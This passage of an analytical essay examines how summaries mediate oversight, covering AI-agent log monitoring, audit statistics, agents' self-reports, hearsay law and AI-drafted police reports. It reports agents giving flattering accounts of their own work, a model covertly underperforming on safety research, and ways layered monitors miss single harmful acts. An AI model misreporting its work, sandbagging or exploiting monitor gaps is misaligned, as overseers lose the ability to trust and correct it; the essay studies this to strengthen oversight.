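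*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues for keeping many human intermediaries who challenge one another, with AI as one more participant. It mainly criticizes using AI to remove or demote misinformation. Designers can't know that a system does this reliably unless they know which claims are misinformation, and to know that, they already need a reliable way to identify it. According to the paper, expert consensus probably doesn't easily solve this problem, because experts disagree, change their minds and sometimes agree for practical reasons.

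The circularity is less of a problem for summaries, because a tester can compare a summary with its source without knowing whether the source is right. The problem returns when a model has to choose between conflicting sources. Human editors face the same difficulty, but different editors make different choices, and readers can see that they disagree.

Other intermediaries can be useful even if most people ignore them. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people use the shared summarizer and the other 200 rely on independent intermediaries. When the summarizer is wrong, about 180 people have the right answer. They would lose a vote by 820 to 180, but someone who asked ten people at random would have about an 86% chance of hearing the right answer at least once, which would give them a reason to check the source.

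The 200 can do this only if their intermediaries do not rely on the summarizer. A newspaper that writes its articles from AI Overviews adds its name to their claims without checking them independently. It could check them by sending a reporter to Harrow Bay, but it would have to pay for the trip.

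## Overseers who read summaries instead of the record

Safety staff at AI companies, police supervisors and judges have less choice than a newspaper about whether to check the record, because checking is their job. But they often rely on summaries because the records are too long to read. A session in which an AI agent operates a computer might run to 200,000 tokens. If that were all text, it would be about 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading, and a thousand such sessions would take one person about five working years. Reading a 300-token summary of each session would take two days.

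An overseer who believes a bad summary may clear an agent that did damage, or approve a police report that keeps the wrong person in jail.

### How an activity log becomes a report

Layered summaries have been a tool of oversight since at least 2021, when researchers at OpenAI published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They had a version of GPT-3 summarize short passages of a book, then summarize groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A person could judge any single step by reading only the text that went into it, so people could help train the model on books they had never read.

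Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use applies the same idea to logs. Sumers and colleagues explain that filters which judge one interaction at a time miss harms that appear only across many interactions. A single request to click a button looks the same whether it comes from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The first layer of summaries records what the user wanted and what happened. The second, usually covering one user, breaks the activity down by type and analyses possible harms. A model also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether staff review the case.

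The model has descriptions of known harms but is also instructed to flag others. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. Anthropic's companion system, Clio, summarizes and groups interactions across many users to find broader trends.

The full record is harder for overseers to read when agents work for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring of whole trajectories, the full sequences of an agent's actions. The longer a trajectory is, the more it has to be condensed before a person can review it.

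### What a clean audit leaves open

Anthropic's staff compared first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the user was doing harm. A rating of "Mostly", which allowed minor faults, counted as a pass. The summarizer was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and newer models would presumably do better.

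The second layer is harder to check because it contains inferences about hundreds of interactions. Staff first read the report on a user. If they agreed that it pointed to misuse, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of the others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable. But this procedure is better at catching reports that wrongly suggest misuse than reports that wrongly make a user look harmless, because staff had no reason to open the originals behind a harmless-looking report.

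A random audit avoids that bias. Imagine that an auditor picks 300 claims at random from a system's summaries, compares each with the log and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one claim in a hundred is wrong, which is far better than the rates measured for AI Overviews.

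An overseer may care much more about one line of the log, such as the one recording that an agent deleted a customer's backups. If the first layer keeps such lines 95% of the time, and the second keeps 95% of those it receives, the chance that the line reaches the overseer is

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

If each layer of summaries keeps 95% of the decisive lines it receives, about 10% never reach the overseer. The audit of 300 claims could not have revealed this loss, because a missing line, like an omitted caveat, leaves no claim to check. The second layer may keep less than 95%, because it has to fit hundreds of summaries into one report. If it keeps only 80%, 24% of decisive lines are lost overall.

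Repetition protects against this kind of loss. A click farm might leave traces in 100 interactions, and if the first layer dropped nine in ten, about ten would probably remain, but the agent deletes the backups only once. Layered summaries are therefore better suited to finding patterns, which is what Anthropic built them for, than to catching a single disastrous act.

Rare cases also barely affect average accuracy. If one interaction in 10,000 involves serious misconduct, a summarizer could misreport every such case and lose only 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of 300 interactions would have about a 3% chance of including at least one. The summarizer may well be worse at these cases than at routine ones, because a model that fills gaps with whatever usually happens will get the unusual log wrong.

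### Agents that describe their own work

So far, nothing in the summarizer's task or training has favoured one version of events over another. But an agent that finishes a job and writes "I fixed the bug, and the program now works" is reporting on its own work. If its training rewarded work that graders liked, and the graders relied partly on the agent's own account, then training also rewarded accounts that made the work look good, which biases the agent's reports even without any intention to deceive.

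OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. Such omissions are hard to detect from a report, since everything it says the agent did could be accurate.

Other faults in self-reports have more ordinary causes. In Zyskind's study of literature searches, models rejected most of the wrong descriptions when they checked the papers separately. Some misreporting therefore seems to arise during writing, and separately asking the model to check each claim against the record can catch it. By contrast, the investment agent that kept copying its notes about a new attack in Kuwait misreported its earlier work because it relied on notes that were already wrong.

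A biased report can still be informative, especially when it goes against the bias. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks, and reports success on 99% of the tasks it completes and half of those it doesn't. A report of success should raise an overseer's confidence that the agent completed the task only from 80% to 89%. A report of failure should raise their confidence that it failed from 20% to 93%. On these figures, an overseer with limited time should spend it checking reports of success and accept reports of failure without checking them.

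Handing the log to a second copy of the same model removes some of the bias but leaves the habits the two copies share. If training has taught the model to treat any program that runs without an error message as finished, the copy will probably agree that the job is done. A related model from the same developer may have the same habit. Both copies can probably count deleted files correctly, but they are more likely to make the same mistake when judging whether the work was good.

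### Second-hand evidence in court

Courts have dealt with relayed evidence for centuries. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. If a nurse testifies that a porter told her a driver had run a red light, the porter may have seen badly, remembered wrongly, lied or meant a different car. A lawyer could explore these possibilities by questioning the porter under oath in front of the jury, but questioning the nurse can only establish what he told her. Courts therefore exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, usually because the circumstances of the statement compensate for the lack of cross-examination. When one out-of-court statement contains another, US federal rules require an exception for each.

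The exceptions to the hearsay rule take account of self-interest. If a speaker is unavailable, a federal court may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Courts are warier of self-serving records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train driver gave the railroad a statement about a crossing collision and died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement as a routine business record, but the Supreme Court held that it didn't qualify because its main use was in lawsuits, not in running trains. An automatic log of an agent's commands is more like a routine record, while the agent's closing account of how well it did is closer to the driver's statement.

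Another federal rule lets a party use a summary to prove the contents of records too long to examine conveniently in court, but the party must make the originals available to the other side. This seems a good model for overseers, because an opponent with a strong motive to find mistakes can check the originals, and the judge doesn't have to read everything.

The hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A court may therefore exclude a person's out-of-court statement because nobody can question the speaker, yet the same obstacle is part of the reason the rule does not apply to a machine's output.

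The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, compares AI output to expert opinion instead. Under Rule 702, an expert's testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party might avoid that test by presenting AI output through a witness who only ran the system and does not know how it works.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to AI output offered without an expert witness. Under the committee's May 2026 revision, the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The other side would have to receive notice.

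A draft note to judges addresses several problems with summaries. It lists questions for judges, including whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand, so a good average on routine material would not be enough. Other questions cover what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. To guard against laundering, the note also advises judges to consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

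None of this is law. The committee published its first version for comment in August 2025, and in May 2026 it decided not to recommend action yet. According to Proskauer, a law firm, the committee above it took the same view in June and sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* shows that the committee had scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

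Some commenters on the first version thought there was no problem to solve yet, and most considered the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, answered that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Even if judges adopt Rule 707, many summaries may fall outside it, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The rule might cover a model's conclusion that a user's activity amounts to fraud but not a plain summary of a conversation, even if that summary omits the sentence on which the case depends.

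### Police reports drafted from audio

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to write police reports from the audio, but not the video, of officers' body cameras. The draft contains bracketed gaps where officers can add what they saw. The officer edits the draft, signs an acknowledgement that they have reviewed it, and copies it into the department's own system.

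Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it affects whether someone stays in jail before trial and what plea bargain they get. Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in many cases nobody cross-examines the officer. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted in a California State Senate press release, says that "too often, police narratives become the default truth".

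Audio alone can mislead. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that wants police to stop using such tools, asks what happens if the software treats a suspect's repeated "yeah" as agreement or a confession when he only means that he is listening. In another EFF article, the deputy police chief of Anchorage, Alaska, said that the software cannot capture what officers saw unless they mentioned it aloud.

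*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that additions and omissions could strengthen a weak case or weaken a strong one, and cites a witness statement in which a drafting tool called ADA invented a detail. It adds that translation software might tone down offensive language that is evidence. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* also reports hallucinations in the first phase of a British trial of AI-written witness statements.

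A police report has an advantage over most summaries because the officer was there and answers for the text. That helps only if the officer reads it carefully. Axon disclosed that a bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers get around its safeguards against submitting unread reports. The experiment by Spearing and colleagues also showed that a misleading report can change what its reader remembers.

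When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software did not save its drafts. If a finished report stated that "the subject made a threatening gesture", nobody could tell whether the officer had seen the gesture and added it or the model had guessed it from the audio. An Axon product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied convincingly that a word-processed report comes from one person's thinking, while Draft One combines the officer's account with text from a company's software. The differences between the draft and the final report are the best evidence of which words came from the officer and which came from the software.

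Supervisors are supposed to catch errors the officer misses. The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave a set of 80 reports to 92 supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of nearly 22 years. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports had been drafted with Draft One. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which ones. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

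The accuracy result is not very strong. Its *p*-value was 0.038, and with six independent ratings, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 21% of the time. All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports, but one person's ratings of the same report tend to be correlated, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. The accuracy ratings also measure only how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors. The ACLU takes the study as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled by AI writing. The approval rates are less reassuring, because they were the same with and without AI assistance, and noticing a weakness protects nobody if the supervisor approves the report anyway.

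California enacted SB 524 in October 2025, requiring police to disclose when AI helped write a report. Only Utah had required this before, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, police agencies must maintain a policy requiring each such report to name the program, carry a prominent notice and include the officer's signature confirming that the facts are true. An AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, but agencies must keep the first one for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and what footage it used.

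AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides summaries of this law that show how detail gets lost between layers of summary. A longer, machine-generated summary correctly includes the requirement that agencies maintain a policy on disclosure. According to the short description at the top of the page, agencies simply disclose their use of AI and retain "drafts generated by AI". The law only requires them to keep the first draft, so if an officer generates a report three times and uses the third version, the agency could discard that version, which matters most.

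### Keeping the record and checking against it

Keeping the full record is the most important safeguard, because every other check depends on comparing the summary with it. The record should come from a camera or from software that logs actions as they happen, not from the agent's or officer's later description. Privacy is a harder problem than the cost of storage. Anthropic gives its summaries the same access controls as the original conversations, and notes that having staff read conversations nobody has flagged could intrude on users. Outside auditors would need access under similar limits, because if only the company that made the summarizer can open the log, no one else can check the summaries against it.

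Quotations with exact locations make the record quicker to use. If a summary quotes the command that deleted the backups and gives its line number, an overseer can find it in seconds, and ordinary software can confirm that the words match. This catches invented and altered claims but does little about omissions, and a model can still choose accurate quotations that give a false impression. Anthropic's staff were therefore right to read randomly chosen interactions as well as the ones the model cited.

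Random audits are the best way to estimate how often a summarizer fails, provided some of them start from the log and check whether each important event appears in the summary. Auditors also need a list of summaries to sample from. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 Draft One reports by searching for the disclosure notice each one carried. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list theirs, so nobody could have drawn a random sample.

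A purely random audit must be large to catch rare events. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one event that occurs in one interaction in 10,000, an auditor would need to read about 30,000 interactions. But if all such events involve deleting files or sending money, and only 1% of interactions do either, reading 300 from that 1% would give the same chance. The auditor should still read a few others, in case the guess about where trouble occurs is wrong.

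A second summarizer can search much more of the record than a person can, but how much it helps depends on how many mistakes it shares with the first. If each summarizer omits about 10% of decisive lines, and half of the lines each omits are the same, about 5% will appear in neither summary. A model from a different developer is more likely to make different mistakes. The second summarizer should work from the original log, because reading the first summary or the agent's own account may lead it to repeat their errors. The overseer can then check the record wherever the two summaries disagree, and spend some of the remaining time checking places where they agree.
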